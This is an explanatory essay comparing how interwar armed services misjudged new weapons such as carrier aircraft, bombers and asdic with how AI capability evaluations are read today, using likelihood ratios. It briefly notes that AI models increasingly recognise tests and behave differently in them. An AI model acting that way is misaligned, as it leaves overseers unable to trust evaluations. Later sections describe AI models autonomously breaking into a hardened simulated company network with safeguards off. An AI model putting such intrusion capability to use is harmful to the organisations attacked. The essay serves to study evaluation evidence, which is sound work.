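# Why established organizations misjudge disruptive capability shifts, with lessons for AI forecasting

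## What armies, navies and air forces had to judge between the wars

The interwar period runs from the armistice of November 1918 to the Second World War, which began in Europe in September 1939 and reached the United States in December 1941. The armed services of the major powers had to decide how far to rely on new, fast-changing technologies: aircraft flying from ships, long-range bombers, tanks, submarines and the devices for finding them, and later radar. For each one, they had to judge whether a capability shift was under way, meaning a change in what a technology can do that is large enough to make existing plans, forces or rules wrong. Some of their judgments were badly mistaken, and most of the mistakes came to light only when the fighting started.

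The popular account of the period sets a few visionaries against many traditionalists. Singer's *Lessons on Defense Strategy from the Interwar Years* tells this story through American officers such as Billy Mitchell, the Army airman who campaigned for an independent air force and was court-martialed in 1925, and John Herr, the chief of cavalry, who was still defending the horse before Congress in 1939. Singer's third example, William Moffett, fits the story less well. He did more than almost anyone to give the US Navy its air arm, but he was a former battleship captain who worked patiently through the Navy's bureaucracy.

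Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, goes further and denies that the Navy's leaders were blind to aviation. They had fragmentary evidence and limited budgets, rival groups of specialists were pressing them, and a wrong choice would have been expensive. Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, warns that historians work backwards from a famous victory or defeat, and so tend to leave out the arguments and accidents that made the decision hard at the time.

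### Two decades without a great war

Murray points out that submarine warfare, strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's cities and industry), tactics combining infantry, artillery and tanks, and even carrier warfare had all appeared in early form by November 1918. But nobody knew how far each would develop, or how soon.

The First World War had tested the services' judgments, and that testing stopped when the war ended. Murray borrows a comparison from the historian Michael Howard, who imagined a surgeon giving up real operations for twenty or thirty years, reading books and practising on rubber dummies, and then going back to patients. The services watched the fighting in China, Ethiopia and Spain, but until 1939 there was no general war among the great powers to show them which of their judgments were wrong.

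Money was short too. On 15 August 1919 the British War Cabinet told the services to assume that the empire would fight no great war for ten years, which became known as the Ten Year Rule. In February 1924 Ramsay MacDonald, the new prime minister, told the Commons that his government had had no occasion to revise the instruction (Hansard, 1924). In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, persuaded the government's defence committee that the ten years should always run from the current date. The Cabinet did not drop the rule until 1932.

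Spending on the British Army fell from £974 million in 1918/19 to £45.4 million in 1922/3, and reached its lowest point, £35.9 million, in 1932/3. *Interwar*, a chapter on the British and Commonwealth armies, gives these figures but rejects the idea that Britain simply disarmed. As a share of national output, defence spending in the mid-1920s was not much lower than in the years before 1914. The Ten Year Rule, the planning assumption that Britain would not fight a major war for ten years, had little effect on service plans before 1924. From 1925 to 1932 it served mainly as a way for the Treasury to hold down spending.

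American governments were at least as thrifty. Murray dates full-scale rearmament to 1938 for the US Navy, September 1939 for the Army's air forces and only the summer of 1940 for the rest of the Army.

Navies also had to work within the Washington treaty of 6 February 1922, in which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their fleets. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets total replacement tonnage for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It gives aircraft carriers a separate allowance of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy.

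The Washington Naval Treaty classed every carrier in existence or under construction in November 1921 as "experimental", so a navy could replace it at any time. The treaty also let each power build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the usual limit of 27,000, using hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. According to the U.S. Navy's own account, this encouraged navies to turn battleship and battlecruiser hulls into carriers, perhaps unintentionally.

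The US Navy converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga* into carriers under that clause. In *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, van Tol (1997) writes that without the treaty the Navy would have finished them as battlecruisers, and finds no compelling evidence that any navy would have had a larger carrier force without naval limits. So a treaty meant to save money on battleships gave the US Navy two large ships for learning what carriers could do.

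### The weapons and the bodies that judged them

Aircraft carriers let a fleet scout and strike far beyond the range of its guns. The Royal Navy had pioneered them with HMS *Furious* in 1917. Long-range bombers might defeat a country by attacking its industry and cities, without first defeating its army and navy. Tanks, which the British first used in 1916, had helped infantry cross trenches, and armies had to judge whether they could do more, perhaps as an army's main force. German submarines had come close to cutting off Britain's supplies in 1917. The British response was asdic, their name for early sonar, which finds a submerged submarine by the echo of a sound pulse. Radar detects aircraft and ships in the same way, using radio waves. The British first demonstrated it in February 1935, which left only a few years to judge it before the war.

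In most armies, the general staff judged new capabilities. This body of officers planned operations and wrote doctrine, the service's official account of how it would fight. In Britain, the Admiralty ran the Royal Navy and the Air Ministry ran the Royal Air Force. For most of the period, the Air Ministry also controlled the aircraft that flew from the Navy's ships, so those in the Navy who wanted better carrier aircraft could not order them.

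The US Navy's senior advisers sat on the General Board, which Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, traces from its founding in 1900. The Secretary of the Navy wanted professional advice but feared that a true general staff would grow stronger than the civilian secretary, so he gave the Board no executive power. It recommended which ships to build and what they should be like, but Congress voted funds directly to the Navy's technical bureaus, whose chiefs guarded their independence. From 1921 the bureaus included a Bureau of Aeronautics under Moffett. The Board could therefore be right about a weapon and still not get it, and a bureau with funds could keep developing a weapon the Board doubted.

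### Miss, false alarm and the matter of dates

Anyone judging a claimed capability shift can miss a real one or raise a false alarm by accepting one that is not real, or not real yet. A miss leaves a service with the wrong forces when war comes. The harm from a false alarm is easier to forget because it consists of things the service no longer has, namely the proven ships it scrapped and the money it spent on a machine that did not work.

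In the early 1920s the General Board, with false alarms in mind, warned sea powers against relying on "mere theories as to the future development of new and untried weapons". Herr made almost the same argument in 1939, when he told Congress not to assume that "the untried machine can displace the proved and tried horse". The argument was reasonable when the Board made it but not when Herr did, because nearly twenty years of engineering had taken place in between.

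Van Tol gives the physical reasons for the Board's caution. He writes that in the 1920s bombs could not sink ships, and naval aircraft could not have carried bombs that did. Torpedoes could, but he describes the approach needed to drop one as nearly suicidal against a ship with anti-aircraft guns. His claim about bombs holds for aircraft operating from ships against a defended fleet, though land-based Army bombers did sink an old German battleship at anchor in 1921. By December 1941 neither limit still applied. Japanese carrier aircraft wrecked the American battle line at Pearl Harbor, and three days later land-based Japanese aircraft sank two British capital ships under way off Malaya.

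The claim that aircraft could destroy a battle fleet was wrong in 1921 and right in 1941, so whether someone was right to make or deny it depends on when they did so. According to Van Tol, the strongest version of the claim, that carriers could act as an independent striking force against targets at sea and on land, became true only in 1944.

An organization can be right about a new capability and still buy it too early. The Royal Navy was right about carriers before anyone else, but its four early ships were built before anyone understood what sustained flying from a deck required, and it had no money to replace them. Their limits shaped the aircraft it could use and then its ideas about how to use them. The US Navy nearly made a similar mistake in 1927, when a board recommended five small carriers of a design that proved unsatisfactory.

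One remedy is to pay for experiments early and for mass production late. According to *Interwar*, Churchill intended the rolling Ten Year Rule to hold back large orders without hampering new ideas, and the Army stayed free to try out weapons. In 1937 the General Board similarly opposed building carrier aircraft in large numbers because each type was soon out of date. But factories and trained men take years to produce, so the order to expand has to come before there is proof. In December 1938 Britain's Cabinet Secretary thought the scale of preparations about right, but added, "I wish we had started rearming a year earlier".

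### How much a result should change a judgment

No level of caution lets a committee avoid both false alarms and missed shifts, because rejecting more claims to reduce false alarms also means missing more real shifts. Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. A standard measure of the quality of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a result if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

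Suppose a householder suspects a leaking pipe under the floor. On the street, 10 in every 100 houses have such a leak. Of the houses with leaks, 80% get an unusually high water bill, but so do 20% of the houses without leaks, because of guests or a new garden. A high bill therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. Among 100 houses, 8 of the 10 with leaks and 18 of the 90 without will have high bills. A high bill therefore raises the probability of a leak from 10% to 8 in 26, or about 31%, so a leak is still less likely than not.

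The general rule works with odds, the chance that something is true set against the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In the example, multiplying odds of 10 to 90 by 4 gives 40 to 90, which is the same 31%. A normal bill is also evidence, with a ratio of 20/80, or a quarter, and it lowers the probability of a leak from 10% to just under 3%.

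Now suppose the householder finds a damp patch on the wall in a very wet month, when 90% of leaking houses and 85% of sound ones have one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the probability of a leak rises only from 10% to 10.5%, even though the patch may alarm the householder far more than the bill did. If two high bills come from the same faulty meter, the householder cannot multiply the odds by 4 twice.

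The same result can have a different likelihood ratio for each claim it is used to test. The sinking of an anchored battleship in 1921 was strong evidence that a bomb could break a battleship's hull. It was much weaker evidence that bombers could stop a fleet that was moving and shooting back, since the anchored ship would probably have sunk whether or not they could. Two honest officers could watch the same trial, agree on the ratio and still disagree afterwards because they had started with different odds that the claim was true. In practice, nobody between the wars had the probabilities needed to calculate the ratio, and the arguments were largely about what they might be.

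### The same problem with AI

AI companies and governments now have to make the same kind of judgment about AI models. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can or will do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a score. It is saturated once the best models score near the top, because it can then no longer distinguish between them.

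A result from 1 December 2026 shows the difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models by having them try to break into simulated company networks it builds. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

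An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. Much of the result's value as evidence comes from that failure, because a test that weaker models also pass has a likelihood ratio near 1. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the success is strong evidence of what the models can do but little evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do. How much it should raise a company's or government's confidence that such a model could break into a working firm's network with staff defending it depends on how often a model without that ability would still have solved the simulation.

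The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes the two errors from the policymaker's side and calls the choice between them the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use.

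Part of this gap has no interwar parallel. Target ships did not behave differently because they were targets, but AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A safe model and an unsafe one that has recognized the test are then both likely to behave well in it, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

AI capabilities also change faster than military ones did between the wars. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, models had beaten the hardest network the institute had built since. A false claim about AI can become true while a government is still consulting on it.

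Decision-makers get surprising news about AI as a test score, an incident or a forecast. These draw on six kinds of evidence, and armies, navies and air forces had a version of each between the wars.

| Kind of evidence | Between the wars | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staged tests, in which the organizers fix the conditions | Bombing anchored ships; sonar trials | Benchmarks and other prepared tasks |
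| Exercises | War games (simulated battles under written rules), fleet exercises, army manoeuvres | Simulated networks and workplaces in which a model acts over many steps |
| Evidence from abroad | Foreign wars; reports from attachés, the officers posted to embassies | Models from rival companies and countries |
| Measurement in use | Checks on where bombs actually fell | Studies of AI in real work; records of incidents |
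| Studies of organizations | Histories of how the services reached their decisions | Reviews of how companies judge their own models |
| Scored forecasts | Published predictions about the next war, set against what happened | Dated predictions of AI progress, checked when they fall due |

Studies of organizations, unlike the other kinds of evidence, are evidence about the people doing the judging. They cannot show whether a tank or a model works, but they can show how likely a favourable report would have been even if it did not, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The interwar services most lacked measurements from actual use, since a bomber force could not measure its aim against a defended city until there was a war. AI companies can watch hundreds of millions of people use a model within weeks of its release. That is a real advantage for judging ordinary work, but it helps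 much less with rare and severe harms, where people must decide, as they did in 1938, before the event that would show whether they were right.

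## Weapons tests under set conditions: ships bombed in 1920–21 and sonar trials

The US Navy bombed old warships in 1920 and 1921 to find out how bombs damage ships. Billy Mitchell had told Congress that Army airmen could sink any ship in existence, and he wanted to prove it in front of witnesses. The newspapers wanted to know whether battleships were obsolete. People tried to settle all three questions with the same few bombing runs, and the quarrel afterwards was largely about which ones had been settled. Britain's trials of asdic, its early sonar, caused no such public quarrel, although the country's food and fuel supplies depended on interpreting them correctly.

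### The *Indiana*, 1920

The Navy ran its first tests privately in October and November 1920, using the *Indiana*, an obsolete battleship at anchor in Chesapeake Bay, to measure aim and damage separately. Aircraft dropped only dummy bombs, to establish what share would hit. To measure damage, crews set off live bombs placed on the deck and exploded other charges under water at measured distances and depths while instruments recorded the pressure on the hull.

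The Navy had treated the results as confidential, but photographs of the damage reached the newspapers in December, and in January 1921 Mitchell cited the experiment to a House committee. The Navy then published a report by Captain William Leahy, its director of gunnery exercises. A wire story that week, *Can't Destroy Warship with Aerial Bombs*, gives the report's conclusion as the "improbability" of bombs destroying a modern battleship or putting it completely out of action.

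Army and Navy observers disagreed about the damage from the same explosions, the New York Herald reported on 20 February 1921. The Navy found that the damage was local and that men inside closed, armoured turrets would probably have gone on fighting. One underwater charge caused a slight leak, which the Navy did not consider serious because the ship filled only for lack of her watertight doors. The Army observers focused on an 1,850-pound British bomb exploded between the funnels, which wrecked the superstructure and lifted one funnel onto the next deck. They estimated that the same bomb would kill everyone on the deck of the newest battleship, put out every light below and fill the boiler rooms with gas. They admitted they could not tell whether it would get through the armour over the engines.

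Even the hit rate was in dispute. Correll (2008) reports in *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* that the Navy scored the dummy bombs at 11%, while other evidence pointed to about 40%. A diagram in the Herald suggests how such a gap could arise. It plotted 251 bombs dropped from 6,000 feet against the outline of a modern battle cruiser. Of these, 55 struck the outline and another 50 fell in a "danger zone" of water around it. The caption counted all 105, or 41.8%, as destructive. Whether a bomb that lands in the water counts as a hit depends on what it does to the hull, and in early 1921 the Army and Navy disagreed about that.

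Mitchell called the conditions so artificial that they amounted to deceit. Horwood and Price (2021), in *'A Fundamental Weapon'*, studied the files of the Naval War College and found instead a serious effort to measure what bombs do, with hit rates that impressed the Navy. They add that the public argument missed the fact that the Navy expected to fight far from land, where its bombers would have to fly from ships, and that the charges exploded on the *Indiana* were already heavier than any such aircraft could carry.

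### Arguing over the rules

Under pressure from Congress, the Navy agreed to joint tests in the summer of 1921. The targets were the old American battleship *Iowa* and German warships that the United States had promised to destroy by 9 August. Officers of both services met in Washington on 10 and 18 May to settle the rules. According to the minutes in the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921), the Navy's Captain Kurtz said the purpose was to learn the effect of explosives, not to try out tactics. The tests would therefore start with small bombs and end with large ones, with pauses for inspectors to go aboard.

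Mitchell wanted to attack as he would in war. "We want to follow up our attacks and push it," he told the meeting. Captain Watts of the Navy answered that this was all right for destroying a ship, "but we want to determine the effect". He explained that if a 2,000-pound bomb sank a destroyer at once, nobody would learn how many 250-pound bombs it could survive.

Mitchell also objected to the Navy's ban on torpedoes and to its putting a naval officer in charge of Army aircraft, which he thought illegal. He objected to the site too, which was about 70 miles from Langley Field, the Army's base, when he could have had deep water 30 miles off Cape Hatteras. Correll concludes that the Navy made the tests as difficult as possible for him. Captain Alfred Johnson, who directed the air operations, defended the site in his 1959 account, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*. He explains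 that the water off Hatteras was too deep for anchoring the targets and that the Army would have needed a second base there. The minutes support Johnson's point about the second base. They also record that Mitchell won concessions, including freedom to attack the destroyer as he chose and the right to score at least two hits on the battleship with his largest bombs, and that he declared everything satisfactory at the end.

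### The *Iowa*, a moving target

The *Iowa*, which the Navy had fitted with radio control so she could steam with nobody aboard, was the only target that moved. On 29 June 1921 aircraft had to find her somewhere along 220 nautical miles of coast, between 50 and 100 miles out. An Army airship located her within two hours, according to *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 2* (2019), an article on the naval history site Naval Gazing. Navy seaplanes then attacked with 85 practice bombs and scored a handful of hits, although she was making only 6 knots. Most of the misses fell around the bow, which suggests that the airmen overestimated her speed.

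Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, counted two direct hits from 80 bombs dropped on the slow-moving *Iowa*, or 2.5%. Supporters of the battleship found that figure reassuring, but Johnson, though a naval officer himself, thought they were wrong to. The seaplanes had bombed in shifting winds from 4,000 feet, twice the height used in the other tests, and the *Iowa* was small by the standards of the time. Johnson calculated that the same bombs would have scored 15 hits, or 19%, on a ship the size of the German battleship *Ostfriesland*. Three weeks after the *Iowa* test, airmen scored 16 direct hits with 64 bombs, or 25%, on the *Ostfriesland* at anchor. The *Iowa*'s slow movement therefore reduced accuracy less than the 2.5% figure implied. Nobody found out how much a fast-moving target would have reduced it.

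Mitchell kept his bombers out of this test because of the risk to crews and machines over open water. He had some reason to worry, as Naval Gazing describes a fuel-pump part in his best bomber that became unreliable after about two hours in the air. But however effective its bombs were, a bomber that could not safely search for a ship 100 miles out was not yet a threat to a fleet there.

### The *Ostfriesland*

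Aircraft sank a German submarine, a destroyer and a light cruiser before the main event on 20 and 21 July. The *Ostfriesland* was a real dreadnought, a big-gun battleship of the type that had fought at Jutland in 1916, with several layers of protection against mines and torpedoes. She lay at anchor without crew, guns or fighters to defend her. A line of destroyers seven miles apart marked the way from the coast. Johnson's 1921 article gives the bombs and hits for each attack:

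| Date and attackers | Bomb | Dropped | Direct hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July, Navy | 250 lb | 33 | 8 |
| 20 July, Navy | 550 lb | 8 | 4 |
| 20 July, Army | 600 lb | 11 | 1 |
| 21 July, Army | 1,000 lb class | 5 | 3 |
| 21 July, Army | 2,000 lb | 7 | 0 |

The direct hits did little damage because none of the bombs got through her armour. The near misses did far more, since water carries the shock of an explosion to the hull. By the second morning the ship was three feet down by the stern, with her engine rooms partly flooded. Some of that flooding was not caused by the bombs. Naval Gazing reports that a tug's crew had gone aboard for souvenirs and left most of the watertight doors open, and that valves had given way while she was under tow.

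Johnson and Mitchell had both expected near misses to do the most harm. Some months earlier, a 100-pound live bomb had damaged a minesweeper's condenser by falling fairly close to her, and the two men had discussed what that meant. Mitchell planned his final attack around near misses. On 21 July Johnson told him to send at most three 2,000-pound bombs. Mitchell sent eight aircraft, one of which turned back, and signalled that they would continue until they had scored the two direct hits the agreement allowed. They were unlikely to reach that limit because his crews had orders to aim for the water beside the hull. The first bomb fell at 12:18, three burst close enough to do extensive damage, and the ship rolled over and sank at 12:40.

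The inspectors never saw the damage from the last bombs, and the Navy never carried out the planned tests of armour-piercing bombs. Horwood and Price therefore call the sinking "technically useless". This goes too far, because the sinking showed that a bomb in the water could count as a hit, a question the two services had not settled after the *Indiana*.

### What each side made of it

On the first evening, a naval officer told a senator that the odds were a thousand to one against the bombs sinking the ship. The Press's *Bombs and Battleships* (1921) reported that by September naval men were saying the tests had only proved what everybody already knew, and that in war the ship would have survived almost undamaged.

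Some of the Navy had known. In February Admiral William Sims, president of the Naval War College, had told a House committee that the American fleet would easily lose to one with a proper air force, and that he would rather put money into carriers and aircraft. Officers like Sims learned almost nothing from the sinking, but those who had shared the thousand-to-one view should have learned a good deal. Claiming that everybody had always known let them avoid admitting it.

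The Joint Army and Navy Board, a committee of senior officers from both services, published its conclusions on 19 August 1921. It called the battleship "still the backbone of the fleet". It found that the aeroplane had added to the dangers battleships faced but "has not made the battleship obsolete". According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2021), the board noted that the targets could not manoeuvre, fire back or control their damage. According to JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021), it also pointed out that darkness, fog and bad weather would greatly hamper aircraft searching for ships.

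Popular accounts repeat only the board's sentence about the battleship. Horwood and Price quote other passages, in which the board called the carrier "a type essential to the highest efficiency of the fleet" at a time when the United States had none. As far as the board knew, no aircraft able to carry a bomb effective against a major ship had ever flown from a carrier, but it expected that to change. Apart from the word "backbone", its report described the situation in 1921 well.

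Mitchell wrote his own report, which reached the newspapers in September. He claimed that his men, given a free hand, would have left none of the ships serviceable after ten minutes. He had not run such a test, and his claim again concerned ships that could not shoot. He wanted an independent air force and the Navy wanted to keep its own aircraft, so neither side had much reason to ask for a trial that might weaken its case.

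### How far the sinking should have moved anyone

Suppose a fair-minded officer in June 1921 gave a 20% chance to the claim that bombers of the day could defeat a defended fleet at sea. If the claim was true, two days of bombing would almost certainly sink an anchored, empty ship, say with 95% probability. If it was false, the ship would still very probably sink, say with 90% probability, because the test had none of the guns, fighters, speed and distance that would protect a fleet at sea. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. A sinking would therefore move the odds from 20:80 to about 21:80, raising the officer's estimate from 20% to about 21%.

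A harder test could have changed the estimate a lot. The two services could first have agreed how close a near miss had to be to count. The Navy could then have run the *Iowa* at full speed, turning, and asked bombers to find her and attack from above the effective height of anti-aircraft guns. Good bombing would have been likely only if the claim was true. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody in 1921 calculated any.

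| Result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored, empty ship sinks | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Bombers do well against a fast, turning ship | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Bombers do badly against a fast, turning ship | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 10% |

The sinking of the *Ostfriesland* was better evidence for a narrower claim, that a 2,000-pound bomb bursting alongside could break a dreadnought's hull. If that claim was true, the chance of her sinking was perhaps 90%. If it was false, the chance was perhaps 30%, because souvenir hunters had left her doors open and she had no crew aboard. Her sinking was then three times as likely if the claim was true, which raises a 20% belief in it to 43%. With the doors shut and a crew at the pumps, that 30% might have been 10%, and the same sinking would have raised the belief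 to 69%.

The Navy later ran a cleaner test of the hull on the *Washington*, an unfinished modern battleship that it had to give up under the naval treaty. Naval Gazing reports that she stayed afloat for three days in heavy seas, with nobody controlling the damage, after being hit with three 1,000-pound charges and two simulating torpedoes. Her armoured deck stopped a 1,444-pound bomb, and gunfire eventually sank her. In 1925, according to Time, the General Board argued that explosions alongside modern ships did not seriously endanger them.

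In 1921, after the German ships had sunk, a Navy squadron carried out something close to the harder test, using the torpedoes that the rules had excluded. It made practice attacks on four battleships steaming at 17 knots off the same coast. Johnson recalled in 1959 that the squadron "made a fine score", but he gave no figures. He added that Japanese aircraft in the Second World War sank American warships at sea by dive-bombing, torpedoes and suicide attacks, and that he knew of no American warship under way that a high-flying bomber had hit. Level bombing, which both sides had argued about in 1921, turned out to matter least against a moving fleet.

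### Asdic and the conditions of its trials

An asdic transmitter under a ship's hull sends a short pulse of sound in one direction, and if the pulse hits a submarine, part of it echoes back. The transmitter's direction gives the submarine's bearing, and the echo's delay gives its distance. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in sea water, so an echo that returns after two seconds means the submarine is about 1,500 metres away, since the sound has to travel there and back. The operator searches one narrow beam at a time, about a mile long, and turns the transmitter a few degrees between pulses. Layers of warmer and colder water can bend the beam, and the operator can hardly distinguish the echo of a surfaced submarine from that of the waves.

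Asdic came just too late for the First World War, so the Royal Navy knew it only from trials and exercises. Those went well enough to impress the Naval Staff, the officers who planned operations at the Admiralty. In 1937 the staff wrote that Britain could "face the future with confidence" and that submarines would meet a defence that "to a large extent robs them of their chief advantage, i.e., their invisibility". The staff also thought that Britain had not come as close to defeat by U-boats in 1917 as it seemed at the time.

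Murray quotes these passages in a 1981 article for the U.S. Naval Institute and contrasts them with how the Navy had tested its methods. It had tried them only by day, in good weather, in limited areas and for short periods, and almost always to defend the battle fleet rather than slow merchant convoys. The submarines in these tests were under water, where asdic could find them.

In the last year of the First World War, U-boats made more than a third of their attacks in the Atlantic and British home waters at night on the surface, and almost double that share in the Mediterranean, according to a book extract on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines in the 1930s, planned to use the same method. British submariners were interested in it too. The Friends of the Royal Navy Submarine Museum record that British submarines in the Mediterranean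 practised at night without lights, and that Captain Ruck-Keene "at last" got this accepted for the combined fleet manoeuvres of 1939.

A successful daylight hunt for a submerged submarine known to be in the area was good evidence that asdic could hold a contact once a ship had one, but poor evidence that it could protect a convoy. The hunt did not test whether U-boats could get in among merchant ships on the surface after dark. A better trial would have sent a slow convoy with a realistic number of escorts on a passage of several nights and let the submarines attack however they liked.

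### Overconfidence, or knowledge in the wrong place

Stephen Roskill, the official historian of the Royal Navy's war, gave the standard account. He argued that faith in asdic led the Navy to think it had mastered the submarine, so it neglected anti-submarine tactics, especially for convoys, and was surprised when German submarines attacked on the surface at night. Murray similarly attributes British optimism to a mistaken belief that submarines would attack only while submerged.

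Franklin (2001), in *British anti submarine tactics 1926-1940*, used official and private papers and found much more work on tactics than Roskill acknowledged. The Navy's specialists did not believe that asdic could sweep even a small area clear of submarines. They thought a ship within about ten miles of an accurately reported submarine had a fair chance of hunting it down. Franklin argues that they also knew submarines could attack on the surface, but had no effective answer to this until radar.

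He attributes the mistake to how the Naval Staff was organized. Planners and operational staffs thought asdic could search wide areas of ocean, although the experts knew it could not. When war came, the planners and staffs sent ships that might have done more good escorting convoys on largely fruitless patrols.

Much of this is consistent with Murray's evidence, because he quotes the staff, while the caution Franklin cites comes from the specialists. Roskill's strongest claim, that the Navy held no exercise in protecting a merchant convoy between the wars, is wrong. Another extract on Weapons and Warfare concedes this but still maintains that the Navy understood convoy badly. The claim of surprise is also weak, given the record of 1918 and what British submariners were practising. But Franklin's case does not answer Murray's complaint about the trials, because the Navy did not regularly test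 its escorts against surface attacks at night, even though some officers knew that U-boats might make them.

Franklin finds that in the first nine months of the war, ships with asdic had a good chance of destroying or damaging a U-boat that gave itself away nearby. Murray's own figures support this, since Germany lost 28 submarines at sea in the first year and brought only 35 suitable for the Atlantic into service. But Franklin's check ends before the U-boats turned to massed night attacks on the surface, so it shows only that asdic worked under conditions fairly like those of the trials.

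The criteria for success matter in the sonar exercises too, and *Britain's anti-submarine capability, 1919-1939* (Franklin, 2003) devotes an appendix to those used at Portland, the Royal Navy's anti-submarine base. Within weeks of the 1921 bombing tests, the airmen and the US Navy had publicly attacked each other's scoring. Asdic, the British sonar, had no such critics, partly because it was secret, and the people who best understood its limits worked for the service that relied on it.

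A realistic convoy trial in, say, 1936 could have shown the planners that hunting patrols would find little and that convoys needed more escorts, though it would not have produced a radar set small enough for an escort. The naval writer Russell Grenfell warned in 1938 that Britain was building too many large ships and too few small ones for anti-submarine work, and the Admiralty did not begin substantially increasing its anti-submarine forces until 1939.

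## Capability tests of AI models

People who test AI models fix the conditions in advance, as the US Navy did when it anchored the *Ostfriesland*. They choose the tasks, decide which tools the model may use, limit its time or budget, and set a scoring rule. They also supply a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, so that the model can work through a task step by step. A score therefore measures how a model performs with a particular scaffold and budget on particular tasks.

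The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began its hacking tests with public capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a program or machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, that proves success. These puzzles are easy to score, but Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes them as too simple and unrealistic, with little of the monitoring that real defenders do. They also test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to get from a starting point to a set goal.

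A model could do well on the puzzles and still struggle on a cyber range. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, it finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Even this range had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize models for setting off alerts.

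### A hardened network with nobody on watch

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The office, management and research networks also have separate account systems, so an intruder who took over one would not automatically control the others (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

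Each model started on a computer attached to this network, with hacking tools but no account. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research department's Windows machines. The testers told it only this goal. They had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier test networks, but not in this one.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

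A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs may still fail sometimes. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time, since 0.78^12 ≈ 0.05. GPT-6 Astra's unfinished runs also matter, because a run may be more likely to stop early when the model is stuck.

The cost of using AI to break into networks fell quickly. In April 2026, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) used AISI's data on The Last Ones to estimate that each complete success by Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500, while an experienced person would charge $1,750 to $2,625. Bowley concluded that the person was the better buy "at least today". Eight months later, a model was getting through a much harder network for $168.

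### What the break-ins are evidence of

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path by itself in a carefully designed company network. Several conditions limit how far the results apply to real companies.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Testers switched off the models' safeguards | The public versions refuse many such requests |
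| Protective software ran, but no person or AI responded to intrusions | Nobody could notice an intruder and disconnect a machine |
| A router had the wrong settings | The models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines |
| Credential Guard, which protects stored logins in Windows, was off | Attackers often steal logins from one machine to get into the next |
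| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onward | Some flaws with published fixes may have remained open |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Most companies' networks look very different |

The router error gave the attackers help that the organizers had not intended, like the watertight doors that souvenir hunters left open on the *Ostfriesland*. But a ship's crew would have shut the doors, whereas real networks often have wrong settings that nobody has noticed, and skilled attackers find and use them. The error weakens the evidence that the models could have got in from outside, but it hardly affects the evidence that they could move through the network once inside.

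Zero Energy's small size and lack of old equipment may have made it harder to attack than many real companies, which have forgotten servers and employees who click on bad links. But it had no security staff, which made it easier to attack. GPT-6.2 Astra was active for 15 hours in the median run, which would have given an alert security team time to catch it.

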